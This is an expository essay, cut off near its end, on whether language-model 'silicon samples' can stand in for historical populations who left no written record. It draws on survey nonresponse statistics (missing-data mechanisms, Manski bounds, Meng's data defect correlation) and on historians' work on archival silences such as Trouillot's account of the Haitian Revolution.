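# Can language-model simulations stand in for people who left no written record?

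## What it means to simulate people who left no record

Large language models are the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since the early 2020s, social scientists have been giving these models survey questions and economic games and asking them to respond as a particular kind of person would, such as a retired teacher in Ohio or a conservative voter under thirty. The resulting set of answers is called a silicon sample. The method appeals to researchers because people are expensive to survey and many refuse. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) suggests that simulation might, among other uses, reduce non-response bias (the error that arises when people who refuse differ from those who answer) and help researchers explore historical counterfactuals.

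*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers justify silicon samples, and one of the ambitions it lists is simulating past subjects for whom no data exist. An unrecorded population is a past group whose members left few or no words of their own in surviving records, whether or not other people wrote about them. Researchers can measure how far off a simulation of a living group is by surveying a few hundred of its members, but they can't do this for an unrecorded population.

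### Degrees of absence

That definition covers some very different situations. Take the druids of Gaul. Julius Caesar, who conquered the country, reported in his *Gallic War* that they thought it wrong to put their teachings in writing, and nearly everything in ancient texts about them comes from Greek and Roman outsiders like him. So there is text about druids, some of it detailed, but none by them. Several living societies are in much the same position. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, built simulated members of six small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Yanomami of the Amazon, from accounts "written mostly by WEIRD people". (WEIRD is psychologists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.)

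Other people survive only in fragments of the record. The United States censuses of 1850 and 1860 counted enslaved people on separate schedules, where a typical line gives a person's age, sex and colour beneath the owner's name, but not the person's own name. Court files can hold more, perhaps a few sentences of testimony in a clerk's paraphrase, but only on what the court wanted to know. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, describes a project by Cummins and Noble that extracts religious language and economic information from British wills of 1300 to 1850. A will is good evidence about the person who made it, but it has only one line about the servant who inherits a coat.

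Then there are people about whom nobody wrote anything. After the last ice age, hunters lived on Doggerland, a plain that now lies under the North Sea. Trawlers have brought up their tools and bones, but no one knows what language they spoke, let alone what they thought of their neighbours. Even they are better off than most, since a group with no trace of any kind would not have a name to discuss it by. For most of human history nobody could read or write at all, as the psychologist Michael Varnum pointed out in an interview for Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*

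### How a model comes to answer as someone else

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers with no useful content. Training software feeds it a stretch of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every "token", a word or piece of one), and then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of words. The end product is a conditional probability distribution,

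P(next word | all the words so far),

and the model writes by drawing a word from it, adding that word to the text, and drawing again. Neuman and Coleman (2026), in *The Third Ambition*, call the trained model a "condensate" of what people have written, and add that the writing in question leans towards Western, English-language and literate sources and away from oral traditions.

In persona prompting, a researcher puts a description of a person before a question, which shifts the probabilities of the model's possible answers. The researcher wants to know P(answer | question, member of group G) among real people. The model supplies P(answer | question, *a description of* group G), which depends on the words that tend to follow such descriptions in the training text. Algorithmic fidelity is the degree to which the second distribution matches the first, and training a model to predict the next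 word does not guarantee a close match. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue against thinking of large models mainly as intelligent agents. On their view, a persona prompt is more like a library query than an interview.

The description can be a line of demographics or a whole narrative backstory. In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) present a platform that uses such backstories, and report that the model's answers came closer to real Pew Research Center survey results than they did with plain persona prompts. A "digital twin" puts one real person's interviews or earlier survey answers in the prompt, so it can't be built for anyone who left none.

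González Bonorino and colleagues used persona prompting to simulate people whom others have described. Their software ran a Google search on what characterizes a given tribe, split the pages into chunks, selected the most relevant ones, and had a model condense them into a cultural profile. They then gave the profile to GPT-3.5, already an old model when the work came out in January 2025, and told it to respond as a representative member of the tribe. They tested it on the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say, and the ultimatum game, in which the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The researchers set the stake at a day's wage, went through the possible splits in steps of ten percent, and ran each task 100 times per tribe.

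The agents for the Machiguenga and Tsimané, who cooperate mainly within families, were more self-interested than those for the Aché, who share their catch. That fits what anthropologists have observed. The agents also rejected ultimatum offers more often than the real people had. The 100 runs are 100 draws from one model with one profile, so their spread reflects the model's randomness. There is no particular reason to expect it to match the differences between 100 Machiguenga.

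A general model is also poorly suited to simulating past populations because its training data includes text about later events. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that instructing the model to forget those events does not reliably work. A prompt cannot confine the model to its older sources either because, as Neuman and Coleman explain, training does not store different sources in separate places. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) adds that recent periods dominate online text and can crowd out older ones. Companies also retrain their models to be helpful and inoffensive, and a model trained to avoid demeaning stereotypes is a poor guide to a society that took them for granted.

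Researchers have two other ways to produce a period voice. They can fine-tune a general model by training it further on a smaller collection of old text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that this produced prose good enough to fool an automated judge, though human readers could still tell it from real period prose. Showing a contemporary model examples of period prose worked less well. Researchers can instead train a model from scratch only on text from before a chosen date, as with Talkie, a historical language model whose training text predates 1930. This prevents hindsight if the texts are dated correctly, but it doesn't help represent people who wrote none of them.

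### The 2024 proposal

The best-known case for using language models trained on historical text in psychology is *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, an opinion piece published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2024. In it, four psychologists (Varnum, Nicolas Baumard, Mohammad Atari and Kurt Gray) suggest treating the models' outputs as the responses of "faux individuals" from past societies. According to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, which quotes the piece, their examples include comparing how cooperative Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese are in economic games, and exploring attitudes to gender roles among ancient Persians or medieval Europeans.

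In his Scientific American interview, Varnum explained that psychologists who study cultural change cannot run experiments on the dead, so they rely on proxies such as divorce records, crime figures or the vocabulary of old books. Atari and Henrich (2023) had already urged historical psychologists to develop better ways of measuring minds through texts. Meanwhile, models trained on modern text had reproduced modern results. Varnum cited a test on 70 survey experiments in which simulated and real results correlated at about 0.9; Hullman and colleagues put the correlation at roughly 0.85 and note that the models overestimated effect sizes. Varnum was also encouraged by a known flaw in current models, which resemble Western, English-speaking populations more than others, presumably because those populations wrote most of the training text. A model trained on a different society's writing might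 therefore resemble that society.

The inference is reasonable, but it supports a resemblance only to the people who wrote. Varnum and his co-authors concede that surviving texts are probably not a representative sample of the people of their time, that elites wrote most of them, and that "it could be hard to generalize from these models". In the interview, Varnum called the problem "really vexing" and offered two partial remedies. One is to use what psychologists know about social class today to adjust the model or reweight its answers. The other is to compare the results with whatever other historical sources reach beyond the elite. He also expected the work to start with the last 100 or 150 years, for which there is more text.

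The second remedy looks sound where such sources exist. The first assumes that being poor shaped a Roman's mind in roughly the way it shapes an American's, which is close to one of the things a psychologist would want to find out. The proposal's own examples also include at least one unrecorded population, Viking Age Scandinavians, who left mostly short runic inscriptions. The sagas about them were largely written by Christian Icelanders in the thirteenth century, so a model trained on sagas would primarily model those Icelanders.

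### The case for hope

Researchers may be able to use a model to learn about people who could not write, as well as about authors, because many landlords, priests, doctors, judges and visiting strangers wrote about these people often. Such accounts are biased, but they are still evidence. Historians still read Caesar's account of Gaul, for example, because they can learn something about Gaul from it.

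People also have much in common. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) presented pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked each which life they would prefer. The model's choices helped to predict the people's. If what makes a life attractive (health, money, decent work) varies only moderately between societies, a model that has learned those preferences from people who write may be roughly right about people who don't.

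Lastly, a model can combine scattered material. No historian can read every parish register, travel book and trial report that mentions farm labourers, and a pattern too faint to notice in any one of them might show up in a model trained on them all. Neuman and Coleman suggest that when differently built models give the same response, their agreement is itself a finding.

The argument from testimony seems the strongest of these, but it depends on how reliable the testimony is. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Neuman and Coleman themselves observe, most large models probably learn from much the same body of text. The appeal to common humanity works best for universal traits, which we could attribute to the Doggerlanders without a simulation, but the interesting questions are mostly about how a group *differed*. The appeal can also become circular. Varnum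 hopes that historical models could test whether certain psychological patterns, such as differences between men and women in sexual strategy, are part of human nature. But anyone who trusts the simulated Romans *because* human psychology is much the same everywhere cannot then use them to show that it is. The historian Benjamin Breen raises a more basic objection to the whole enterprise in the subtitle of an essay on knocking on wood: "Most of human nature is never written down".

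### Hypothesis, prediction, evidence

How much this matters depends on how a researcher uses the output. The least demanding use is to treat it as a hypothesis to test, which is how González Bonorino and colleagues present their Yanomami results. No one had published field data on the Yanomami for these games. The simulated players kept more for themselves than the other tribes' agents did, yet often rejected low offers from others. Real Yanomami might do the same, and an economist can run the games with them to find out. Little is lost if the guess is wrong. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "simulate-then-validate" and consider it suited to exploratory work, though they warn that biased models can also lead researchers to pursue effects that do not exist. For druids, validation is mostly impossible. A historian can check a simulated druid against the texts and the archaeology, but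 these contain no evidence on many of the points that make a simulation tempting.

To make predictions with a known error rate, a researcher tests the model on a random sample of cases with known answers, counts how often it is wrong, and expects it to be wrong about as often on the remaining cases. This can work very well, but the error rate applies only to the population that supplied the test cases. For example, if a model is wrong about living Americans 15 percent of the time, its error rate for Roman slaves is still unknown.

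Treating an output as evidence means letting it change one's belief about the group. Probability theory has an exact condition for when it should. For a claim C about the group,

odds of C after seeing the output = odds of C before × P(output | C true) / P(output | C false).

Suppose a historian is 50 percent confident that Gaulish farmers shared freely with strangers, and a simulated farmer then shares freely. If the model would produce that answer 90 percent of the time were the claim true and 30 percent of the time were it false, the historian should now be 75 percent confident. If the model would produce it 90 percent of the time either way, the historian has learned nothing. This is a real possibility, because ChatGPT was consistently generous when González Bonorino and colleagues ran it with no tribal profile.

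A simulation is evidence about the farmers only if its answer depends on what they were like. If they were stingy, an observer must have noticed and written it down, the text must have survived and reached the training data, and the model must have learned it and retained it through later retraining. If any of these steps failed, the output will still be fluent but worthless as evidence about those farmers in particular. No observer left a written account of the people of Doggerland, so a simulation of them can offer only what can be inferred from people in general.

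People do change their minds in response to such outputs. Yakura and colleagues had 240 British and American participants predict the moral judgements of either Talkie or a contemporary model, GPT-5.5. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who predicted Talkie's judgements, and only from 5.54 to 5.39 among the others. The study was about present-day participants, and Yakura and colleagues state that interacting with such a model does not establish what people of the period believed. To ask whether language models can stand in for people who left no written record is to ask when, if ever, a simulated answer *ought* to change anyone's opinion of the people it imitates.

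## What survey statistics says about filling in missing people

Survey researchers worried about missing people long before anyone tried to simulate them. American election polls now commonly get answers from fewer than 2 percent of the people they try to reach (Dominitz and Manski, 2025, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*), so pollsters have to assume something about the rest. The same mathematics applies to a historian working from old letters and to a language model trained on those letters.

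An invented district has 1,000 adults. Of these, 200 left letters, and 70 percent of the letter-writers approve of the church court. Historians in the example know from a tax list where everyone lived, but not what the other 800 thought. The last row of the table gives those 800 people's true views.

| | Town | Villages | Whole district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |
| Left letters | 120 | 80 | 200 |
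| Approval among letter-writers | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Approval among everyone else (hidden) | 40% | 27.5% | 30% |

Altogether 140 letter-writers and 240 of the others approve, so the true figure for the district is 38 percent.

### How large the error is

The obvious estimate is the 70 percent from the letters. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, derive how far off such an estimate will be. The average for everyone is a weighted average of two groups:

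average of all = (share present × average of those present) + (share missing × average of those missing).

The two shares add up to one, so subtracting this from the average of those present leaves

error = share missing × (average of those present − average of those missing).

This is the nonresponse bias of a mean. In the district it comes to 0.8 × (70 − 30), or 32 points.

Because the formula multiplies two quantities, a low response rate alone doesn't determine the size of the bias. Groves and Couper illustrate this with a survey of spending on clothes in which respondents average $201 a quarter. If 40 percent of people are missing and they average $228, the estimate is $10.80 too low. If 5 percent are missing but they average $501, the estimate is $15 too low, a larger error despite the much higher response rate. If 40 percent are missing and they average $501, the estimate is $120 too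 low.

There is decent evidence that this matters in practice. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measured bias. It also describes a comparison between a quick Pew survey with a 25 percent response rate and a more thorough one that reached 50 percent. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items. (Both surveys still missed at least half the people, so their agreement can't rule out an error they shared.)

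This is encouraging for pollsters, but less so for historians. Many people ignore a pollster for reasons mostly unrelated to the questions, such as being busy at dinner time. In most past societies, whether someone left letters depended on wealth, sex and schooling, which are related to almost any attitude a historian would ask about. When nearly everyone is missing, the first factor in the formula is close to one, so the bias nearly equals the difference between the people who wrote and the people who didn't.

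### Why the people are missing

Whether anyone can correct the error depends on its cause. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three such processes, called mechanisms, and usually credit the distinction to that paper. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that it didn't mention the simplest of the three.

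In that simplest case, data are missing completely at random, meaning every value has the same chance of being lost. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. In the district, this would happen if all 1,000 adults had written letters and a flood had then destroyed four out of every five boxes, regardless of their contents. The surviving letters would be a fair sample of all the letters written.

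Data are missing at random if whether a value is missing depends only on things that were observed. A scale might fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, but if someone noted the surface each time, an analyst can allow for it. The name is unfortunate, because the selection can be severe. Townspeople in the example were almost four times as likely as villagers to leave letters, and that alone would be harmless so long as, within each place, approving and disapproving people wrote equally often:

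P(left letters | opinion, residence) = P(left letters | residence).

This condition fails in the hidden row of the table. Of the 160 townspeople who approve of the court, 96 left letters, or 60 percent. Of the 120 who disapprove, only 24 did, or 20 percent. Perhaps people with a grievance avoided writing it down, or the court's clerks chose which letters to keep. The opinions are missing not at random, because the chance that one is missing depends on the opinion itself, even among people from the same place.

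Modern surveys have the same problem. *Support for the Survey Sponsor and Nonresponse Bias* describes a survey sent out in two versions, one under a university's name and the other under that of the March of Dimes, an American health charity. Supporters of the charity were more likely to answer either version, which biased the questions related to support, and the bias was larger when the charity's name was on the survey. An archive that an institution kept for itself probably has a similar bias. The National Research Council reports that people who do volunteer work also answer surveys more readily. This holds within demographic groups as well as between them, so adjusting for demographics doesn't remove the bias.

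A historian of the district could not find out which mechanism was at work by studying the letters more closely. Manski (2003) calls the assumption that outcomes are missing at random "non-refutable" in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. The 200 letters would be the same whether the other 800 people loved the court or hated it.

### What follows without assumptions

Manski, an econometrician, starts by asking what the data imply if the analyst assumes nothing at all about the missing. If none of the 800 approved, overall approval would be 140 out of 1,000, or 14 percent. If all of them did, it would be 940 out of 1,000, or 94 percent. In general,

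lowest possible value = share present × approval among those present,

highest possible value = that amount + share missing.

The gap between these worst-case bounds always equals the missing share, which is 80 points here. Finding more letter-writers of the same kind would not narrow it if the missing share stayed the same.

Dominitz and Manski (2024) discuss a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024 in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. Pollsters called more than 113,000 registered voters and reached 1,532. The published margin of sampling error was 2.8 points. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4 percent chose Donald Trump, but the worst-case bounds on his share among all voters run from 0.7 to 99.4 percent.

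Nobody seriously believes that Trump's support might have been 1 percent. Pollsters can compare their past polls with election results, which gives them some grounds for assuming that the people who hang up aren't wildly different from the people who talk. Dominitz and Manski propose stating such assumptions as a limit on the difference. Suppose a historian assumes that approval of the court among the silent 800 was within 20 points of the letter-writers' 70 percent. The bounds then narrow to between 54 and 86 percent, but they exclude the true figure of 38 percent. A more cautious historian might assume only that approval was no higher among the silent than among the letter-writers. That gives bounds of 14 to 70 percent, which include the true figure. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the inference.

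Economists have also tried to model selection itself. A selection model jointly estimates how likely people are to respond and what they would answer, then uses the link between the two to correct the average. It works best with a variable that affects response but not opinion, such as how many times an interviewer had to call. A historian might use the distance to the nearest carrier, if that influenced who sent letters but was unrelated to what people thought of the court. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) reports good results for such a model in simulations, but notes that it depends more on its assumed mathematical form when few people respond and selection is strong, which are the conditions of most archives.

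### What a simulation adds

Now suppose a researcher asks a language model to answer as the missing 800, and 60 percent of the simulated people approve. Adding those 480 people to the 140 letter-writers who approve gives an overall figure of 62 percent, which is 24 points higher than the true figure of 38 percent.

This is still more accurate than the letters alone, which were 32 points too high, but the researcher has no way of knowing that. The next table considers three possible truths about the 800, all equally compatible with the letters. It also includes another estimate, the midpoint of the worst-case bounds, which needs no computer.

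| Approval among the 800 | True overall figure | Error of the letters (70%) | Error of the simulation (62%) | Error of the midpoint (54%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 32 points | 24 points | 16 points |
| 60% | 62% | 8 points | 0 points | 8 points |
| 90% | 86% | 16 points | 24 points | 32 points |

Each method has the smallest error in one row. Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint to a pollster who knows nothing about nonrespondents, because it has the smallest maximum error. Here that maximum is 40 points, compared with 48 for the simulation and 56 for the letters. Anyone who prefers the simulation therefore needs a reason from outside the letters to think that 60 percent is about right.

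Simulating more people won't supply that reason. With 10,000 simulated adults, the standard error of the 60 percent is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000), or about half a percentage point. This is a precise estimate of what the model produces, but the overall estimate is still 24 points too high. Statisticians impute missing values so that later analysis gives valid estimates and honest uncertainty, and a standard error of half a point understates the uncertainty about the 800. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that imputation from observed data alone can bias results when values are missing not at random.

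The training text behind the simulation is enormous, and it is tempting to think that this must help. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why it may not. He proves that for any set of records, however people came to be in it,

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population in the records and σ is the standard deviation of whatever the researcher is measuring. The important term is ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's value on that measure and whether that person is in the records. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero. Without random sampling, even a tiny ρ makes estimates much less accurate when the population is large. Using a large survey of the 2016 American election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005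 for people's reports that they would vote for Trump. With a defect of that size, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random. An analyst who treats the 2.3 million as a random sample will also report a very small margin of error around a wrong estimate.

In the district, f is 0.2, so the middle term is 2. The standard deviation is 0.485 and the error is 0.32, which makes ρ about 0.33, dozens of times larger than Meng's figure for Trump voters. By his measure of effective sample size, the 200 letters give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of two or three adults would. By the same calculation, the simulation's estimate is about as accurate as one from a random sample of four.

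Meng also explains that ρ can't be calculated from the records alone, because it measures a correlation with being recorded, and everyone in the records was recorded. Election results let him work it out afterwards, and he suggests using past elections to form expectations about the next. A historian might borrow a plausible ρ from a better-documented district, but would have to assume the two districts were alike.

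### Weighting the answers of a language model

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling with a correction for unrepresentative training text. They worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Left to itself, the model would produce a skewed mix of people. The researchers write V for a vote and B for a backstory, here a few first-person lines on matters such as age, race, income and party. The model's overall distribution of votes is then

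P(V) = sum over backstories of P(V | B) × P(B),

with the model supplying both factors. Argyle and colleagues replaced the second one. They took their backstories from real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, and had GPT-3 answer for each. The result uses P(V | B) from the model and P(B) from the ANES.

Survey statisticians have an old procedure of this kind, called post-stratification. They split the respondents into groups, take the average answer in each, and weight the groups by their known shares of the population. Manski writes the version for data missing at random as

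P(y) = sum over groups of P(y | group, observed) × P(group).

The two formulas match term by term, except that a language model replaces the observed respondents. With the letters and the tax list, post-stratification gives 0.28 × 80 + 0.72 × 55, or 62 percent, the same as the simulation's estimate. This implies 60 percent approval among the silent 800. So the simulation could have been 24 points off without malfunctioning. A model that had learned perfectly how townspeople and villagers write about the court, and was given perfect weights, would still estimate 62 percent.

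Using real population shares does not correct errors in P(V | B). Argyle and colleagues say their method works "as long as" GPT-3 models P(V | B) well, and that researchers must first check this for the topic and groups in question. They could do so for American voters, whose real answers were in the surveys. Such checks have had mixed results even for living people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) summarizes work showing that simulated samples understate variance and flatten or caricature groups. Simulating the district is harder because it requires the answers of silent townspeople and silent villagers. Their population shares are often easier to get, since a census or tax list may describe people who left no words. A simulation can therefore include the right number of farm labourers and still give them all the opinions of literate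 farmers.

If residence alone doesn't make silent and literate people comparable, longer backstories that add age, trade, debts and religion might. Rubin argued in 1977 that the more background variables a survey records, the more confident an investigator can be that they capture whatever separates respondents from nonrespondents. Manski replied that this has no general foundation, and that data can be missing at random given a short list of characteristics but not given a longer one. Extra detail can help, but it also divides the letter-writers into smaller groups, and some groups soon have nobody in them.

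### People with no chance of entering the record

Groves and Couper write that a survey can support conclusions about a population only if its design gives every member "known, nonzero chances of selection". Outside designed surveys, these chances are rarely known, but every kind of person in the target group must still have some chance of appearing in the data. This condition, called overlap, is written P(in the records | X = x) > 0 for every set of characteristics x that occurs in the group.

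Suppose that 300 of the villagers were bonded labourers whose masters forbade them to learn to write. Post-stratification now needs the average opinion of labourers who left letters, but no labourer left any. Weighting each person by one over their chance of appearing in the archive would mean dividing by zero, because the labourers had no chance of appearing. Even if opinions were missing at random for the other 700 adults, overall approval could be anywhere from 45.5 to 75.5 percent, depending on what the labourers thought. A bigger archive would help only if a few labourers had written letters that went astray.

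A conventional analysis at least makes the gap visible, because the table has an empty cell. A language model will fill that cell with other people's words, without warning.

Using that answer as an estimate therefore requires an assumption of transfer. Let Y be the opinion, X the characteristics that researchers know for both groups, and call the labourers the target and the people who left words the source. The assumption is

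P(Y | X = x, target) = P(Y | X = x, source) for every x in the target.

In words, once researchers have matched the two groups on X, belonging to the unrecorded group makes no further difference. X can't include bondage, because no one in the source was bonded. The model must also have learned the right-hand side correctly. Dominitz and Manski make a similar point about the external validity of experiments, where applying a finding to a population other than the one studied requires assuming invariance.

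Researchers can weaken the equation by letting its two sides differ by a limited amount. If labourers' approval was within 10 points of the other villagers' 55 percent, and opinions were missing at random for everyone else, the range for the district narrows from 30 points to 6 (59 to 65 percent). Almost all of that narrowing comes from the 10-point limit, so a historian who uses it should be able to defend it.

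A much more capable model might not solve this problem. Dominitz and Manski doubt that the current kind of machine learning will do better than people at finding credible assumptions about missing data, though they allow that some future approach might. Their argument depends less on the model's ability than on the information it has. A strong model might well find a neglected court roll that records labourers' words, which would help, but the evidence would then come from the court roll rather than the simulation.

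### When transfer might be justified

Testimony from other people is the most promising route, because it replaces an assumption about the labourers' opinions with one about a witness. Say a steward's notebook describes 100 of the labourers, fairly chosen, and calls 60 of them well disposed to the court. Suppose that everyone who approved seemed to approve, and that a fraction h of those who disapproved hid it from him. Then

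apparent approval = true approval + h × (1 − true approval).

If nobody hid anything, true approval was 60 percent. If h was 0.4, it was 33 percent, and if h was 0.6, it was zero. The notebook alone is therefore compatible with any true approval rate from zero to 60 percent.

But the steward may also have described villagers who left letters of their own. By comparing his remarks with their letters, a historian can estimate how often he misread people. If h is 0.4 for these villagers, and labourers had at least as much reason to be careful about what they said to him, then at most a third of the labourers approved. The historian thus learns a good deal about people who wrote nothing, and needs only a plausible view of which way the steward was biased. A language model trained on the notebook without such a correction would be more likely to learn that 60 percent approved.

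Evidence from other groups can justify a guess about an unrecorded one when a trait varies little across many societies. If good evidence from twenty other districts put approval among bonded labourers between 25 and 35 percent in every one, a guess of 20 to 40 percent for the twenty-first would be reasonable. If the figures ran from 10 to 90 percent, a historian could infer very little about the twenty-first from them. The twenty also have to include people who resemble the target group in whatever kept it out of the written record. A pattern found only among people who could write is no evidence about whether learning to write changes it. Anthropologists can partly fill this gap by interviewing living people who do not read or write, although those people have their own histories and can't simply stand in for medieval labourers.

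Written records may give a more accurate estimate of the difference between two groups than of the level in either one. Groves and Couper show that when a researcher compares two groups, equal biases cancel. In the district, the letters overstate approval of the court by more than 20 points in both the town and the villages. But they show approval 25 points higher in the town, which is close to the true gap of about 27 points. The National Research Council reports the view that relationships between variables can escape bias when averages do not, but notes that researchers have studied this too little. The biases do not always cancel. If the silent villagers had agreed with the villagers who wrote, and only the silent townspeople had differed from those who wrote, the letters would look the same but the true gap would be 2 points.

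## How historians draw evidence from gaps in the archive

The letters from the invented district could not show why 800 people were missing from them. Historians of real places can sometimes find out, because the people who made, sorted and threw away records often left traces of doing so. An archival silence is the absence of people or events from records because of how someone made, kept or used those records. The best-known account of how silences arise is *Silencing the Past* (1995), by the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot. He names four moments when they arise: when people make sources, assemble them into archives, retrieve facts to make narratives, and decide in retrospect which events mattered.

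Trouillot's main example is the Haitian Revolution, which began in August 1791 with an uprising of enslaved people in the north of Saint-Domingue, then France's most valuable colony. By January 1804 the revolutionaries had beaten Napoleon's troops and founded an independent state. France lost more men there than at Waterloo. Yet in *An Unthinkable History*, a chapter of the same book, Trouillot points out that *The Penguin Dictionary of Modern History*, which covers 1789 to 1945, had no entry for Haiti or Saint-Domingue.

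### Four ways to go missing

Plantation account books in the Caribbean leave out many births. Trouillot explains that planters and overseers often preferred not to register a baby who would probably die, since they could always add the child later. In statistical terms, these births are missing not at random, because whether a birth was recorded depended on whether the baby lived. Suppose an estate has 100 births, 40 of the babies die young, and the overseer never enters 30 of those 40. His book will show 70 births and 10 deaths, a death rate of 14 percent instead of 40. A historian who knows about this habit at least knows that the recorded death rate is too low, and can look for suspiciously long intervals between one woman's recorded births.

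Someone also has to keep the sources. The papers preserved by General Donatien Rochambeau, who took over the French expedition, contain more than fifty entries about Philibert Fressinet, a fairly minor French general. They contain eleven about Henry Christophe, one of the leading black generals, and only one about Colonel Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born former slave whose guerrillas forced both French and black commanders to change tactics. A survey statistician would correct for this unequal sampling by giving more weight to the kind of person who rarely appears, but that would not give a historian any more information about Sans Souci than his one entry contains.

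The colonel then disappeared from narratives, although the facts about him were in print. Trouillot built his account of him entirely from memoirs, histories and other works that existed in multiple copies. Earlier historians had mentioned the colonel in passing, often without his rank, his origins or even his first name. In a case like this, the evidence survives but historians have overlooked it, so the remedy is to reread the sources. A language model might be useful for this because it can read far more text than a historian can.

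Historians can also overlook the significance of facts that remain in print. Christophe's soldiers killed Colonel Sans Souci at a meeting during the war. Christophe later became king of northern Haiti and built a palace called Sans Souci. Some foreign writers traced the palace's name to Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam, in Prussia. Historians knew about both the colonel and Christophe's palace, but few remarked that they shared a name. A survey has a similar problem when its questionnaire omits the important question, and correcting for nonresponse won't solve it.

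### Where the comparison with missing data fails

The methods for missing respondents mostly assume that the recorded answers are right, but archives are often wrong about the people they include. In 1790 a colonist named La Barre wrote home from Saint-Domingue that the slaves were "tranquil and obedient" and that he slept with his doors and windows open. Planters recorded many runaways and poisonings, but Trouillot finds that they explained each one separately, by causes such as hunger or jealousy, and so never had to admit a pattern of resistance. When news of the uprising reached Paris, Jean-Pierre Brissot, a founder of the Society of the Friends of the Blacks, told the French assembly that it had to be false because fifty thousand slaves could not have gathered so fast or thought of rebelling on their own.

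A few European writers had warned of a black Spartacus, though Trouillot reads these passages as rhetoric aimed at other Europeans. For nearly everyone else, he writes, the revolution was "unthinkable even as it happened". Reweighting letters like La Barre's would not help, since they are all wrong in the same direction. A language model trained on the European writing of 1790 would probably have reproduced La Barre's view.

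There is another mismatch. Each of the 800 silent adults in the district had an opinion of the court, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Trouillot argues that the Haitian revolutionaries worked out much of their politics as they fought. Most could not read, and their claims were too radical to state before victory had made them real. In one of the earliest negotiations, the leaders' most sweeping demands included three days a week to work their own gardens and an end to the whip. An enslaved cane-cutter in July 1791 may have had no settled view about founding an independent state, in which case a simulated cane-cutter with a clear answer would be supplying an opinion that never existed. (Slaves may also have debated the matter in conversations that nobody recorded. Trouillot complains that historians have barely studied the networks through which they talked.)

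### Clues in hostile records

Records written by hostile people can still be good evidence, especially where the writer recorded something he did not expect. The Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg developed a method for reading such records. In *The Night Battles* he studied trials in Friuli, in north-east Italy, where inquisitors questioned peasants known as *benandanti*, or "good walkers". In 1580 one of them, a town crier named Battista Moduco, said that four times a year his spirit left his body at night to fight witches. His side carried bundles of fennel, the witches carried stalks of sorghum, and if his side won, the harvest would be good.

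The inquisitors were looking for devil worship and kept asking about it. They had no reason to suggest fennel, so the detail probably came from the peasants. The reasoning is the same as in the odds formula for simulated answers. Moduco's testimony is far more likely if people in Friuli held the belief than if an inquisitor had planted it. Ginzburg also traced how later *benandanti*, over some fifty years, came to confess to the witches' sabbath that the inquisitors had expected. Those confessions are weaker evidence of peasant belief, because leading questions and fear could have produced them without it, though they are better evidence of what an inquisition could make people say.

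In *From Archives to Algorithms*, Skarpelis (2026) applies Ginzburg's approach to the file of a Nazi party expulsion trial. The defendant, the racial psychologist Ludwig Ferdinand Clauss, had employed Margarete Landé, whom the regime classified as Jewish. Clauss could have stopped at pleading ignorance, but he argued that Landé, who had lived in both Jewish and non-Jewish worlds, had an insight into "Semites" that "Aryan" researchers lacked. The file thus preserves an argument that Nazi racial science depended on abilities it officially denied. This is good evidence about Clauss, who wanted to use Landé's perspective, but much weaker evidence about what Landé thought.

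Marisa Fuentes often works with less evidence than a trial record provides. Her book *Dispossessed Lives* (2016) is about enslaved women in eighteenth-century Bridgetown, Barbados, and one chapter starts from a 1789 newspaper advertisement for a runaway called Jane. To help readers recognise her, her owner listed the marks on her body, including a brand and "country marks", which people in parts of West Africa cut into the skin.

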